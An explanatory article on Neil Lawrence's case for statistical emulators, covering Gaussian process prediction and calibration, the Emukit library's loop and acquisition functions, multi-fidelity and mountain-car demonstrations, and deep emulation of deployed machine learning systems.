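# Neil Lawrence on statistical emulators, Emukit and decisions under uncertainty

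## What an emulator is and why Lawrence argues for it

A statistical emulator is a fast model that stands in for a slow computer simulation. Its builder runs the simulation a modest number of times, fits the model to the results, and then uses the model to predict what further runs would return. Each prediction comes with a margin of error. Researchers use emulators in aircraft design, robotics and climate science, where a single run can take hours and an analysis may need thousands.

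Neil Lawrence, who argues for wider use of emulation, was a professor of computational biology and machine learning at the University of Sheffield. He then spent three years as Director of Machine Learning at Amazon in Cambridge (*Cambridge appoints first DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning*, University of Cambridge). He took up the DeepMind chair at the University of Cambridge in September 2019 (*Professor Neil Lawrence*, the university's Centre for Science and Policy). While at Amazon, he gave a talk focused on emulation, *Machine Learning and the Physical World* (Princeton University). Its abstract presents emulation as a way to join data-driven machine learning to physical, mechanistic systems.

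In *Emulation of physical processes with Emukit* (2021), Paleyes, Pullin and colleagues, including Lawrence, use "simulator" for any computer program that imitates a real-world system or process. An emulator is a statistical model of the simulator, so they call it a "model of a model". They see three drawbacks in simulators: a simulator can only simulate what its programmers put into it, it may run too slowly for the decision at hand, and working out how uncertain inputs affect its output can take thousands of runs.

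Lawrence shows how an emulator saves computing time with a toy example in *Emulation* (2021), a set of lecture notes. He fits an emulator to 25 evaluations of the Branin function, a standard test surface with two inputs, and then queries the emulator at 100,000 random inputs to estimate the function's average. The Branin function is trivial to compute, but if each evaluation were a fluid-dynamics simulation lasting one hour, 100,000 evaluations would take more than eleven years.

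Emulators came from statistics rather than machine learning. Lawrence credits statisticians, above all Tony O'Hagan, a colleague at Sheffield who was developing these methods when Lawrence arrived there. In 2001, O'Hagan and Marc Kennedy published a much-used account of how to fit a simulator to real data with Gaussian processes. O'Hagan later worked on a large publicly funded project on uncertainty in computer models, called MUCM. MUCM's *Alternatives*, part of the project's toolkit, defines an emulator as a statistical representation of a simulator, which is close to Lawrence's own definition.

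### How a Gaussian process emulator predicts

Lawrence's usual emulator is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Before any run, it treats the simulator's outputs at any set of inputs as jointly Gaussian, with outputs at nearby inputs strongly correlated. Conditioning that distribution on the runs gives a mean and a variance for the output at every other input. Rivera (2026), in *Robust Prediction Variance Estimation for Gaussian Process Regression Under Covariance Smoothness Misspecification*, sets out the general formulas for noisy data. For a simulator that always returns the same output for the same input, the noise is zero, and with a prior mean of zero they become

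$$m(x) = \mathbf{k}(x)^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad s^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}(x)^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{k}(x).$$

Here $x$ is the new input, $m(x)$ the predicted output and $s^2(x)$ the variance of that prediction. The kernel $k(a,b)$ is the assumed covariance between the outputs at inputs $a$ and $b$. After $n$ runs, $\mathbf{y}$ lists their outputs, $K$ is the $n \times n$ table of kernel values between every pair of runs, and $\mathbf{k}(x)$ lists the kernel values between the new input and each run. The symbol $\top$ turns a column into a row. The inverse $K^{-1}$ stops two runs at almost the same input from counting as independent evidence.

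An example with one run shows how the formulas work. It uses the squared-exponential kernel, $k(a,b) = \exp(-(a-b)^2/2\ell^2)$, with a prior variance of 1 and a length scale $\ell$ of 1. The length scale sets how far apart two inputs can be before their outputs are only weakly related. If the run, at $x=0$, returned 1, then $K$ is the number 1, the mean is $e^{-x^2/2}$ and the variance is $1 - e^{-x^2}$. At $x=0$ the emulator reproduces the run with no uncertainty. At $x=1$ it predicts about 0.61 with a standard deviation of 0.80. At $x=3$ it predicts about 0.01 with a standard deviation of 1.00, almost the same as before it had any data, because the run has very little influence at that distance.

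Lawrence uses that standard deviation to decide when the emulator can replace the simulator. In his phrase, an emulator "knows what it doesn't know", so one can use it where its uncertainty is small and should run the simulator elsewhere. This rule requires a numerical tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.5 in the example, one would use the emulator for inputs within about 0.54 of the existing run. Any input farther away would trigger a new simulator run, which would then join the data and extend the range over which one can use the emulator. Emukit, the toolkit that Lawrence's Amazon team built, automates more elaborate choices of this sort.

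The standard deviation $s(x)$ measures only the emulator's uncertainty about the simulator. Paleyes and colleagues distinguish this from the simulator's uncertainty about the real world and from the error due to numerical approximations inside the simulation. Statisticians call the emulator's uncertainty code uncertainty, a term Wilkinson (2013) lists in *GPs for UQ in DACE*. The program's output at each input is fixed, but it is unknown except at the finite number of inputs where someone has run the program. The simulator is also uncertain about the real world because no model is perfect, so even the correct inputs give outputs that differ from the true values, as O'Hagan points out in his *BACCO tutorial*. Numerical error arises because a program that steps through differential equations solves them only approximately. In the one-run example, the zero variance at $x=0$ means only that the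 program's output there is known with certainty.

### The argument from limited computation

Lawrence's general case for emulators starts from Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could analyse all of it. Such an intellect would see the future as clearly as the past. Lawrence takes this to mean that prediction requires data, a model and enough computation. He argues that people would lack the computation even if they had the data and the model.

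His example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each turn, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours and otherwise dies, and a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive. (Lawrence's notes mistakenly have a cell with two neighbours die, but this doesn't affect the argument.) Conway knew all the laws of this universe because he invented them, and anyone can know its state exactly, but people still had to discover what it contains. Richard Guy found the glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid, in 1969. Josh Ball found another travelling pattern, the loafer, only in 2013.

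Laplace described the hypothetical intellect now called Laplace's demon in an essay on probability, and Lawrence thinks the essay's real message is that probability represents ignorance. Lawrence uses the term "Laplace's gremlin" for whatever a forecaster's data, model and computing power don't cover.

Chapter 6 of his book *The Atomic Human* (2024) applies this to people. A complete theory of physics would not directly reveal that hurricanes exist or that water boils at 100 degrees. Working out those consequences would take computation on the scale of Deep Thought, the computer that designs a planet in Douglas Adams's novel. Human brains are far too small for that, so Lawrence argues that people watch what happens instead. When Winnie-the-Pooh drops a stone into a river to push his friend Eeyore to the bank, he relies on having seen similar things before, and so "borrows the computation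 that the Universe has already done for us". In *Week 3*, his notes for a Cambridge course, Lawrence quotes the chapter and extends the idea to emulators. He says a machine learning model can learn the effect of a simulator's rules without computing each step, much as the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution describes the speeds of gas molecules without tracking any of them.

This is a good argument for needing shortcuts, but it does not show that any particular system has one. In Life, for example, one pattern runs a Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer. No method can predict what every program will eventually do, so no emulator could predict every Life pattern. A gas is different because its bulk behaviour is regular, and an emulator needs similar regularity in how a simulator's outputs depend on its inputs. One can find out whether a given simulator has this regularity by fitting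 an emulator and testing it against further runs.

Lawrence uses a story from Formula 1 to illustrate that more computation and more detail do not always help. Racing teams simulate races to decide when a car should stop for tyres. A typical simulation uses each car's lap speed and its top speed on the straight to estimate the probability of overtaking on each lap. An engineer told Lawrence that his new simulation had started well but was getting worse. In one race it had recommended against a pit stop because the team's main driver would have come out behind a car that was slow over a lap but fast on the straight, and so hard to pass. Everyone on the team knew that the other driver belonged to their own development programme and would have moved aside. The simulation did not account for this, and the team thought the call was wrong. The engineers then added a special case for development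 drivers, and over time they added similar ones.

Each change should have made the simulation more realistic. Lawrence concludes that the engineers were mixing levels of detail. The original formula averaged over grudges, favours and team politics, and the engineers could check it against past races. Once the code treated some drivers individually, it became much harder to specify correctly. The same team uses highly detailed airflow simulations to design the car, where that detail is appropriate because the question is different. The story is one engineer's recollection, without figures, so it can't establish how common the problem is, but it does show why the gap between simulator and world needs its own attention. An emulator fitted to that race simulation would have reproduced the mistaken advice, and could have given it with a very small standard deviation. Lawrence proposes comparing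 the simulator with real data as well, and using the emulator to record where the two differ.

### Why he teaches emulation first

In *Week 3*, Lawrence names three alternatives to emulation for connecting machine learning to the physical world. In probabilistic programming, the modeller writes the simulator in a special language, and software then automatically infers its unknown quantities from the data. In approximate Bayesian computation, a cruder method, the modeller runs the simulator with many candidate settings, keeps those whose output is close to the real data, and treats them as an approximate picture of what is plausible. Causal inference is the study of what causes what, and therefore of what an intervention would change.

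Lawrence gives emulation priority partly because it is simple to explain. A machine learning model that estimates its own uncertainty replaces all or part of the simulation. Emulation is also flexible because it needs only the simulator's inputs and outputs, so it works with old code that nobody wants to rewrite. Probabilistic programming, by contrast, requires a simulator built in a particular way. Emulation can also be combined with the other approaches. One could write an emulator as a probabilistic program, do causal analysis on it, or use it to speed up approximate Bayesian computation, which needs many simulator runs.

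These reasons are about teaching. Lawrence says that all three alternatives hold a lot of promise and that each would need its own course. He does not claim that emulators gave better answers in a direct comparison.

### Does an emulator know what it does not know?

The rule for when to call the simulator depends on the slogan, so the slogan needs checking. The outputs $\mathbf{y}$ do not appear in the variance formula above, so for a fixed kernel the stated uncertainty depends on where the runs were, not on what they returned. Changing the length scale in the one-run example from 1 to 3 moves the prediction at $x=1$ from 0.61 to 0.95 and lowers its standard deviation from 0.80 to 0.32. With a tolerance of 0.5, we would run the simulator at that input if the length scale were 1, but use the emulator's prediction if it were 3. Both emulators use the same single run, which is not enough to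 show which is right.

In practice the outputs have an influence through fitting, because software usually picks the kernel's parameters by maximum likelihood, choosing the values under which the observed runs would have been most probable. Lawrence warns in the 2021 notes that this search can settle on a poor answer if it starts from the wrong length scale. The model may fail to extract the signal if the starting value is too small, and it often misses the function's variations if the value is too large. Fitting also doesn't change the form of the kernel, which carries an assumption about how smooth the function is.

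Rivera tested how a wrong assumption about smoothness affects a Gaussian process's 95% intervals. He generated artificial surfaces with two inputs, sampled each at 36, 49 or 100 points with some noise, and fitted a Gaussian process with the squared-exponential kernel, which Lawrence's notes also use. That kernel assumes an infinitely smooth function, but only some of the surfaces were that smooth. Rivera repeated each setting 1,000 times and counted how often the interval at each of three test locations contained the true value. The table gives the range of these frequencies across locations and sample sizes for points on a regular grid.

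| True surface | Coverage, standard variance formula | Coverage, Rivera's corrected variance |
|---|---|---|
| As smooth as the kernel assumes | 91–95% | 96–99% |
| Slightly rougher | 84–91% | 93–97% |
| Rougher still | 76–88% | 88–95% |
| Very rough | 62–75% | 83–92% |

The slogan is largely accurate when the kernel is right. When the kernel was badly wrong, 95% intervals missed the true value between a quarter and more than a third of the time. More data did not fix this. At the centre of the very rough surfaces, coverage was 62% with 36 points and 63% with 100, and the true mean squared error there was more than four times the stated variance. Rivera also proves that when the kernel's smoothness is wrong in this way, the extra error converges to a positive constant as the points fill the space.

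His surfaces were random and his data noisy, so the percentages do not transfer directly to a simulator that always returns the same output for the same input. The problem does occur with such simulators, though, and *On the Inference of Applying Gaussian Process Modeling to a Deterministic Function* (2020) cites reports from 2000, 2011 and 2012 of poor interval coverage in Gaussian process models. *Maximum likelihood estimation and uncertainty quantification for Gaussian process approximation* (2020), a theoretical study of noiseless data, finds that fitting just one number, a scale that multiplies the whole kernel, gives partial protection. The fitted scale tends to grow when the function is rougher than the kernel implies, and the stated variance grows with it.

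The usual way to check an emulator's uncertainty is to hold back some simulator runs, predict each one, divide the error by the stated standard deviation, and look for too many large values. Another check is to count how many held-out outputs fall inside their 95% intervals. *Multivariate emulation of computer simulators* (2015) notes that low coverage suggests the emulator is underestimating its uncertainty. *Diagnostics for Stochastic Gaussian Process Emulators* (2019) compares two emulators of the same toy simulator, fitted to different datasets. For one of them, the true mean often lay outside the 95% intervals. That diagnosis used 50 fresh runs, which is a lot of computation when the simulator is slow. Checks with fewer runs catch only gross failures. If misses were independent, an emulator whose 95% intervals really covered 90% of outputs would still show one miss or none in 20 held-out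 runs about two times in five.

When a check fails, the builder can try a rougher kernel, refit its parameters or choose the runs differently. *Convergence Guarantees for Gaussian Process Means With Misspecified Likelihoods and Smoothness* (Wynne, Briol and Girolami, 2020) discusses all three as ways to limit the damage. Rivera instead keeps the kernel and corrects the variance. He repeatedly sets aside a fifth of the data, compares the squared errors on it with the stated variances, and scales the variance at new inputs by the ratio he finds nearby. The results, in the last column of the table, are much better but still short of 95% on the roughest surfaces. When the kernel was right all along, the corrected intervals were wider than necessary. Rivera thinks that is a fair trade, since working kernels are rarely exactly right. It also looks fair under Lawrence's rule, because an interval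 that is too wide leads to an unnecessary simulator run, while one that is too narrow means a wrong answer is accepted without a run to check it.

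## How Emukit decides what to run next

Lawrence's tolerance rule helps someone decide whether to trust the emulator at an input they already have in mind. An engineer looking for the best wing shape must instead choose which of countless shapes to simulate, and the budget may cover only fifty more simulations. Emukit is a Python library for choosing those runs.

### From GPyOpt to Emukit

Emukit grew out of GPyOpt, a Python library for Bayesian optimisation, which uses a probabilistic model to choose each trial in a search for the best input to a function that takes a lot of time or money to evaluate. Javier González led the design of GPyOpt during a postdoctoral project at the University of Sheffield. GPyOpt worked with GPy, a Gaussian process package also from Sheffield, but users could substitute their own models. In *Week 5* of his Cambridge course notes, Lawrence says that GPyOpt was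 not flexible enough for other uses of an emulator. One of these is experimental design, which chooses the runs that will most improve a model of the whole function.

González and the software engineer Andrei Paleyes then led the design of a more general toolkit at Amazon. Mark Pullin, Maren Mahsereci and several others also worked on it. Lawrence describes his and Cliff McCollum's contributions as "management input".

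Paleyes, Mahsereci and Lawrence (2023) write in *Emukit* that the software was first released in 2019, but a copy of its upload record shows version 0.4.0 on 3 December 2018. Early versions needed GPyOpt until version 0.4.5 removed that dependency in May 2019, according to the release notes on Safety CLI's *Emukit* page.

### One loop for three methods

Bayesian optimisation, experimental design and Bayesian quadrature (the estimation of an integral from a few evaluations of a function) have different aims but repeat the same steps. Emukit has a single loop for all three. The user first defines the range of each input and supplies the results of a few initial runs, often on a grid or at random. The loop then works as follows:

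1. Fit a probabilistic model to the runs so far.
2. Use the model to compute an acquisition function, a score for how useful it would be to evaluate the system at a given input.
3. Search for the input with the highest score. The optimiser follows the score's gradient if it is available. Otherwise, it estimates the gradient numerically or uses a method that needs none.
4. Evaluate the "user function", meaning the simulator or experiment, at that input. Emukit can call a Python function directly, or it can return the input so that someone can do a laboratory experiment and enter the result.
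5. Add the result to the model and, if necessary, refit the model's parameters.
6. Return to step 2 unless the loop has reached its stopping condition.

Step 3 may involve thousands of evaluations, but they take little compute because they use only the emulator. The search usually stops after a fixed number of iterations. This suits a fixed budget, but the search may not have found the best input by then.

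Researchers can replace any of these components without changing the others. For example, they can change step 3 to select a batch of inputs, so that several simulations run in parallel.

### How the acquisition function changes the choice

In experimental design, the simplest acquisition function is the emulator's own variance, $s^2(x)$. Choosing the input where it is highest is called uncertainty sampling. An alternative, integrated variance reduction, scores an input $x$ by how much a run there would lower the variance over the whole input space:

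$$a(x) = \int \left[s^2(x') - s^2(x'; x)\right] dx'.$$

Here $s^2(x'; x)$ is the variance that would remain at $x'$ after a run at $x$. One can compute it before the run because the variance formula does not use the outputs.

The two scores can disagree even in the earlier example with one run at $x=0$. Suppose the inputs of interest lie between −3 and 3. Uncertainty sampling selects one of the ends, since the variance grows with distance from the run. Half of the region that a run at the end would inform lies outside the range, so integrated variance reduction selects about 1.9 or −1.9 instead. A run there would remove 1.52 of the total variance of 4.23, compared with 0.88 for a run at the end. Lawrence calls integrated variance reduction arguably the more principled choice, but says people often prefer uncertainty sampling because it is exact, takes less computation and is easier to optimise.

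In Bayesian quadrature, the score should reflect uncertainty about the integral. A Gaussian process emulator implies a Gaussian distribution for the integral, so a natural score is how much a run would reduce that distribution's variance. In the one-run example, this score selects a run at about 2.0 or −2.0. The software also has to integrate the kernel, so the user must supply a kernel it can integrate, as well as the range of the integral.

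For Bayesian optimisation, Lawrence's notes use expected improvement. When the aim is to minimise the output, this is the average amount by which a run would beat the lowest output so far, counting runs that fail to beat it as zero. If $y_{\min}$ is that lowest output, the score is

$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = \left(y_{\min} - m(x)\right)\Phi(z) + s(x)\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{y_{\min} - m(x)}{s(x)},$$

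where $m(x)$ and $s(x)$ are the emulator's mean and standard deviation. $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $z$, and $\varphi(z)$ is its density at $z$. A lower predicted output raises the score, and so does greater uncertainty.

Suppose the lowest output so far is 10 and there are three candidates for the next run:

| Candidate | Predicted mean | Standard deviation | Chance of beating 10 | Expected improvement |
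|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.5 | 0.1 | almost 100% | 0.50 |
| B | 10.5 | 2 | 40% | 0.57 |
| C | 20 | 4 | 0.6% | 0.01 |

Expected improvement selects B, although its predicted mean is worse than the current best output of 10. A would almost certainly improve on 10, but only by about 0.5. B probably won't improve on it, but if it does, the average gain is 1.4. Uncertainty sampling would select C, which has the largest standard deviation. That would be a reasonable choice for learning the whole function, but a poor one for finding its minimum.

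These choices depend on the accuracy of the stated uncertainty. If the standard deviation at B were 1.5, B's score would drop to 0.38 and the loop would run A. An overconfident emulator can therefore keep the search too close to inputs that already look good. Emukit can partly correct for this by averaging an acquisition function over many plausible values of the model's parameters instead of relying on one fitted value. This helps when the data leave the length scale uncertain, but not when the form of the kernel is wrong, which was the problem in Rivera's experiments.

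Because the loop is shared, users can also reuse a model. Paleyes and colleagues show code that runs 20 iterations of optimisation on a quadrature model and then integrates the same model. This saves simulator runs, but optimisation tends to concentrate its runs near the minimum, so the estimate of the integral may be less certain than one from the same number of runs chosen for quadrature.

### Combining rough and accurate simulators

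Sometimes there is a choice of simulator as well as a choice of input. Engineers may have a slow, accurate simulation of airflow and a fast, rough one. Multi-fidelity emulation combines cheap, rough data and expensive, accurate data in one emulator. The standard formula, which Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed in 2000, is

$$f_i(x) = \rho f_{i-1}(x) + \delta_i(x).$$

Here $f_{i-1}$ is the rougher simulator and $f_i$ the more accurate one. The constant $\rho$ scales the rough output, and $\delta_i$ is a separate Gaussian process that models the remaining difference. If $f_{i-1}$ is also a Gaussian process, the two simulators have a joint Gaussian distribution, so a run of either one updates the predictions for both. If $\rho$ is zero, rough runs provide no information about the accurate simulator.

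Lawrence (2021) demonstrates this with 12 rough and 6 accurate evaluations of the Forrester function, a test function with one input. The combined emulator's mean almost exactly matches the accurate function. A Gaussian process fitted only to the accurate evaluations does much worse, and its uncertainty is poorly calibrated. The example suits the formula because the rough and accurate versions are linearly related.

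His next example is harder. The rough function is $\sin(8\pi x)$ and the accurate one is $(x-\sqrt{2})\sin^2(8\pi x)$. Squaring removes the sign, so rough outputs of 0.5 and −0.5 at neighbouring inputs correspond to almost the same accurate output. No constant $\rho$ can represent that. With 50 rough and 13 accurate evaluations, the linear model fits poorly. The nonlinear version replaces $\rho$ with an unknown function $g_i$, which the model learns from the data:

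$$f_i(x) = g_i\left(f_{i-1}(x)\right) + \delta_i(x).$$

This version fits the accurate function very closely. It feeds the output of one Gaussian process into another, and Lawrence later proposes doing the same with emulators of the parts of a software system. Both demonstrations use noiseless functions with one input, so even 13 accurate evaluations cover the range fairly well. The demonstrations show that the methods can work, but not how much they would save on a simulator with dozens of inputs.

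### The mountain car demonstration

Lawrence's longest example uses the mountain car, a standard test problem in reinforcement learning, where programs learn to act by trial and error. The car starts in a valley with an engine too weak to drive it straight up the hill, so it has to rock back and forth to build up speed. A simple controller with three adjustable numbers sets the force at each step to a constant plus a weighted sum of the car's position and velocity. The reward is 100 for reaching the target, minus a penalty for the force used.

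Lawrence first emulates the reward as a function of those three numbers. Each evaluation is an episode of 500 simulated steps. He tries 25 random controllers, then uses expected improvement to select 50 more. The best controller gets the car to the top. The search takes 75 episodes, or 37,500 calls to the simulator.

To emulate the car's dynamics, he then calls the simulator for a single step at each of 500 random combinations of position, velocity and force. He fits one Gaussian process to the change in position and another to the change in velocity. Chaining their predictions imitates a whole episode, so a second search over controllers needs no more simulator calls. The car again reaches the top, and Lawrence compares the 500 calls with the original 37,500.

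The 75-fold difference comes from emulating single steps instead of whole episodes, which requires a simulator that can start in any state and stop after one step. Lawrence picks the 500 inputs at random for simplicity, so the demonstration shows little about the value of choosing runs carefully. He says uncertainty sampling would cover the space better.

Lawrence points out that the car's dynamics are very simple and that the emulator is less accurate at the edges of the input space. Errors can also build up, since each predicted step is the starting point for the next. He fixes the car's starting position for the search on the emulator, so the resulting controller may not work from other positions.

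A more serious problem is that, for the search on the dynamics emulator, the code in the notes creates a new model of the reward but computes expected improvement from `model_emukit`, the reward model left over from the first search. That model already contains the results of all 75 real episodes. The loop adds each new result only to the new model, so the scores stay the same for all 50 iterations and the search will tend to keep selecting much the same controllers.

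This undermines the comparison because, as the code is written, the search that supposedly needs only 500 simulator calls also uses results from the first search, which made 37,500. The dynamics emulator might still succeed without that help, since 25 of the controllers it tests are random and the problem is easy. Changing one variable name would fix the code, but the 500-call result needs a new run to support it. The same line of code appears in Lawrence's notes for a talk, *Meta-Modelling and Deploying ML Software*.

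The talk notes also report success with 250 calls to the accurate simulator and 250 to a rougher one. This halves the number of accurate calls but leaves the total at 500, so any saving depends on how much less compute the rough calls use. The notes don't give compute figures for either simulator. They also give no result for the 250 accurate calls alone, which would show whether the rough ones helped. The code for this version runs the search with GPyOpt, not Emukit, and leaves out the step that builds the multi-fidelity model.

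### The price of model independence

Most libraries for Bayesian optimisation come with their own modelling software. Paleyes and colleagues said in their earlier workshop paper that replacing this software was impossible or extremely tedious. At minimum, Emukit needs a model that can make predictions and accept new data. Some methods require more, such as integrated variance reduction, which needs a model that can calculate how a new run would change its variance. A user with a specialised model writes a short wrapper that connects these functions to Emukit, and can then use the existing loop.

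Uhrenholt and Jensen used this freedom to find settings for a musical synthesiser that would reproduce a given sound. They designed a new way to model the distance between the synthesiser's output and the target, put it into Emukit's loop, and compared it there with standard Bayesian optimisation. The 2023 paper also describes four projects that used Emukit to develop new methods. Each had at least one Emukit team member as an author, so they are weaker evidence that outsiders find the design easy to extend. The synthesiser work and a study of heavy-ion collisions came from other groups.

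The main drawback of this design is that users have to supply the model. They need to understand probabilistic modelling well enough to choose and check one, and according to the paper, Emukit "cannot be recommended for absolute beginners".

Emukit's use of NumPy also limits its speed. Its components exchange data as NumPy arrays, the standard format for numerical work in Python, but NumPy's linear algebra does not run on graphics processors (GPUs), which can do many calculations at once. A user's model can run on a GPU, but the computer's main processor still limits the full loop. In 2023, Paleyes and colleagues considered this a severe disadvantage compared with BoTorch and Trieste, two libraries that focus on Bayesian optimisation. BoTorch uses PyTorch and Trieste uses TensorFlow, both of which support GPUs. The difference matters most when evaluations are quick and numerous. If each simulation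 takes an hour, a few extra seconds spent choosing the next one matter little.

In return, Emukit offers a wider range of methods. Its developers knew of few Python libraries for Bayesian quadrature or experimental design, although Trieste supported some experimental design. They also wrote that they could not find another Python library for multi-fidelity emulation. That overstates Emukit's position, because BoTorch already included a multi-fidelity Gaussian process model for Bayesian optimisation.

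### The project in 2026

The latest version of Emukit listed on the Python Package Index is 0.5.1. Emukit's core works with NumPy 2, but the project's front page warns that most acquisition functions need GPy, which is "a bit behind". It suggests that users who depend on GPy consider an earlier version of Emukit.

This is awkward because Emukit's main selling point is that it doesn't depend on any one modelling package. Users can connect other models, and Emukit includes a wrapper for the scikit-learn library. But its multi-fidelity models and Bayesian quadrature also come with the optional GPy installation. Much of what Lawrence demonstrates in his notes therefore still depends on GPy, the older Sheffield package.

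The repository and the package index both list Emukit's licence as Apache 2.0. Lawrence gives it as MIT in his notes, apparently by mistake. Both licences allow commercial use and modification, but anyone redistributing the code should follow the Apache terms.

The Alan Turing Institute's AutoEmulate, a newer package, offers "semi-automated emulation" for the part of the work that Emukit leaves to its users. Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, dates AutoEmulate's first release to April 2024 and lists version 2.1.1 in May 2026.

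## Emulating deployed machine learning systems

Lawrence counts a company's production software as a simulator, as well as models of physical systems such as airflow or a car in a valley. To find out what would have happened under other conditions, or to trace an error, the company can run its code on altered inputs and record the output. Engineers call this a backtest. Backtests of a large body of code can be slow, so Lawrence suggests emulating them too.

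His main example is an automated buying system of the kind Amazon uses. One component forecasts demand for each product. Another combines the forecast with delivery times, warehouse space and storage costs to calculate the best stock level. The system then orders the difference between that level and the current stock. Suppose a retailer wants to know how last year's orders would have changed if its forecasts had been 10% higher. It could rerun the code with the higher forecasts. If it had hundreds of such questions, it could rerun the code a few dozen times and fit an emulator to the results.

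A rerun shows what the code would have ordered, but not what customers would have bought from fuller shelves, because the sales records come from a year with the original stock levels. An emulator fitted to the reruns has the same limitation.

### Intellectual debt

Amazon's first website ran on one large program, Obidos. By the early 2000s it was hard to maintain, and in 2006 Amazon replaced it with separate services that communicate over a network. In *Auto AI*, his notes for a talk, Lawrence explains that a single team often owns each service and is responsible for its output, availability and speed. This "separation of concerns" lets teams work quickly, but it leaves nobody concerned with the whole system. At Amazon, he called one result the "L4 to Q4 problem", in which a graduate engineer (level 4) makes a harmful change that the company only discovers in the fourth-quarter results.

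Machine learning makes components harder to separate. In a 2019 seminar, *Machine Learning Systems Design*, Lawrence describes a driverless car whose cyclist detector depends on its road-surface detector. A better road detector can make cyclist detection worse, because the cyclist detector has adapted to the old one's quirks. The same could happen in the buying system. If forecasts had always been too low and the stock component had learned to add a margin, correcting the forecasts would cause overstocking.

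Lawrence calls the inability to explain a software system intellectual debt, as opposed to technical debt, the inability to maintain it. The term comes from *Intellectual Debt* (2019), an essay by the law and technology scholar Jonathan Zittrain, who used it for accepting answers that work without finding out why. Doctors used aspirin this way for most of a century, and Zittrain thinks machine learning will make the practice far more common. Lawrence accepts the idea, but thinks the long-term problem is how components interact rather than how opaque each model is.

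They disagree less than this suggests, because Zittrain also discusses interactions in the 2022 book version of the essay. His example is two Amazon booksellers offering the same used biology book. One set its price at 99.83% of the other's, while the other charged 127.059% of the first one's price. Each full round of updates raised both prices by about 27%, until the cheaper copy cost more than $1.7 million. Both rules were simple, and the trouble came entirely from combining them. A biologist worked out the cause from a few days of prices, but that would be much harder in a system with hundreds of components.

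### Are existing tools enough for single models?

Lawrence thinks teams can deal with a single model if they understand its context and purpose. They can approximate it with a straight line near the case of interest, change one input to see whether the decision changes, or build test sets that check its accuracy and fairness. They should also keep testing the model after deployment, since the world changes even when the code doesn't. He calls this "progression testing" and says the best teams already do it. He considers skipping it a lapse in maintenance, and therefore technical debt.

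This is convincing for a demand forecast, because the retailer can soon compare the forecast for each product with what it sold. The argument is weaker when someone is trying to fool the model. Zittrain describes students who got a Google image classifier to label a photo of a cat as guacamole by making changes that people could not see. An ordinary test set is unlikely to contain such an image. Lawrence acknowledges in *Meta-Modelling and Deploying ML Software* that even millions of training examples leave large regions of possible inputs unexplored.

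Monitoring also doesn't explain individual decisions. *Auto AI* includes the case of a bank that has to explain its loan decisions to customers but doesn't understand its own automated system. Knowing that the system is accurate on average would not help a rejected applicant. Changing one input at a time might help, but the answer could depend on which other inputs the bank held fixed. Lawrence offers no experimental evidence that existing tools are enough, so his claim is best read as a judgement from experience about models with a narrow task and quick feedback.

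### Deep emulation

Lawrence proposes deep emulation for whole systems. Engineers would build an emulator for each component, then chain the emulators to predict how a change in one place would affect the components downstream. The components could be neural networks, simulations or optimisation programs, since an emulator needs only inputs and outputs. If the retailer replaced its forecasting model, it would retrain only that model's emulator. To learn about warehouse space instead of orders, it would attach a different emulator to the end of the chain.

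With two components, the chain is

$$y = f_2(f_1(x)).$$

In the buying system, $x$ could be the recent sales data, $f_1(x)$ the forecast of weekly demand and $y$ the stock level. If both functions are Gaussian processes, the chain is a deep Gaussian process, which Andreas Damianou and Lawrence introduced in 2013. The data for a deep Gaussian process usually include only $x$ and $y$, so software has to infer the values in between. A company that logs its forecasts has those values and can fit each emulator separately.

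The chain also has to carry the uncertainty forward. Suppose the first emulator predicts a forecast of 40 units a week, with a standard deviation of 2. The stock level covers three weeks of demand, so each extra unit in the forecast adds 3 units of stock. The second emulator has a standard deviation of 1 of its own. If the two errors are independent, the standard deviation of the predicted stock level is approximately

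$$\sqrt{(3 \times 2)^2 + 1^2} = \sqrt{37} \approx 6.1.$$

Someone who looked only at the second emulator would think the prediction was six times as precise as it is. More simulator runs would help most with the first emulator, because halving its standard deviation would reduce the total to 3.2, while halving the second's would only reduce it to 6.0.

This formula treats the second function as a straight line over the likely range of forecasts, which can be badly wrong. Suppose the predicted stock level is 120 and the retailer already has 120 units. The best guess alone gives a predicted order of zero. But the retailer can't order a negative amount, so stock levels below 120 don't cancel out the orders from levels above it. With a standard deviation of 6.1, the average order is about 2.4 units. A safer method is to draw many possible forecasts from the first emulator, pass each through the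 second, and look at the spread of results.

Two other problems remain even then. A new forecasting model may produce values unlike any that the second emulator has seen, and a badly chosen kernel could hide how unreliable the emulator's predictions are for those values. Real systems also contain feedback loops. Orders change stock, stock affects sales, and sales become the data for the next forecast. Lawrence recognises the danger of this feedback, but a simple chain doesn't represent it.

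Lawrence calls the automatic deployment of these emulators "highly ambitious". Engineers usually design an emulator for one question, but the number of possible questions grows exponentially with the size of the system. With just 20 data streams, a question could involve changing any of more than a million subsets. Nobody could build all those emulators by hand, so he wants software that chooses the structure, builds the emulator and reuses parts of earlier ones. In *Meta-Modelling and Deploying ML Software*, he also acknowledges that deep Gaussian processes are difficult to implement at scale. The talk demonstrates one on Olympic marathon times, not on a software system, to show how its uncertainty can vary over time.

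### What Lawrence's group built

In December 2019, Lawrence began a five-year Senior AI Fellowship at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. He planned to develop a toolkit for automatically deploying, maintaining and monitoring AI systems, with deep emulation as one of its main methods. Ideally, two people with master's degrees could then maintain a complex system, such as the one that assigns motorcycle taxis to riders for SafeBoda, a company in Kampala.

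Lawrence's group does not appear to have published a working network of emulators on a production system. Its published work is mainly about an earlier step, making the connections between components visible.

For that step, Lawrence proposes data-oriented architectures. In a system made of services, an engineer may have to search through code to learn which data a service uses. In a data-oriented system, components exchange data through shared streams, and the links between streams are explicit. Teams are responsible for the quality of their data as well as for keeping their service running. *Real-world Machine Learning Systems* (Cabrera, Paleyes and colleagues, 2023) surveys deployed systems to find out how far they follow these principles and why. It offers practical advice and lists open challenges, but a survey can't show that such an architecture reduces intellectual debt.

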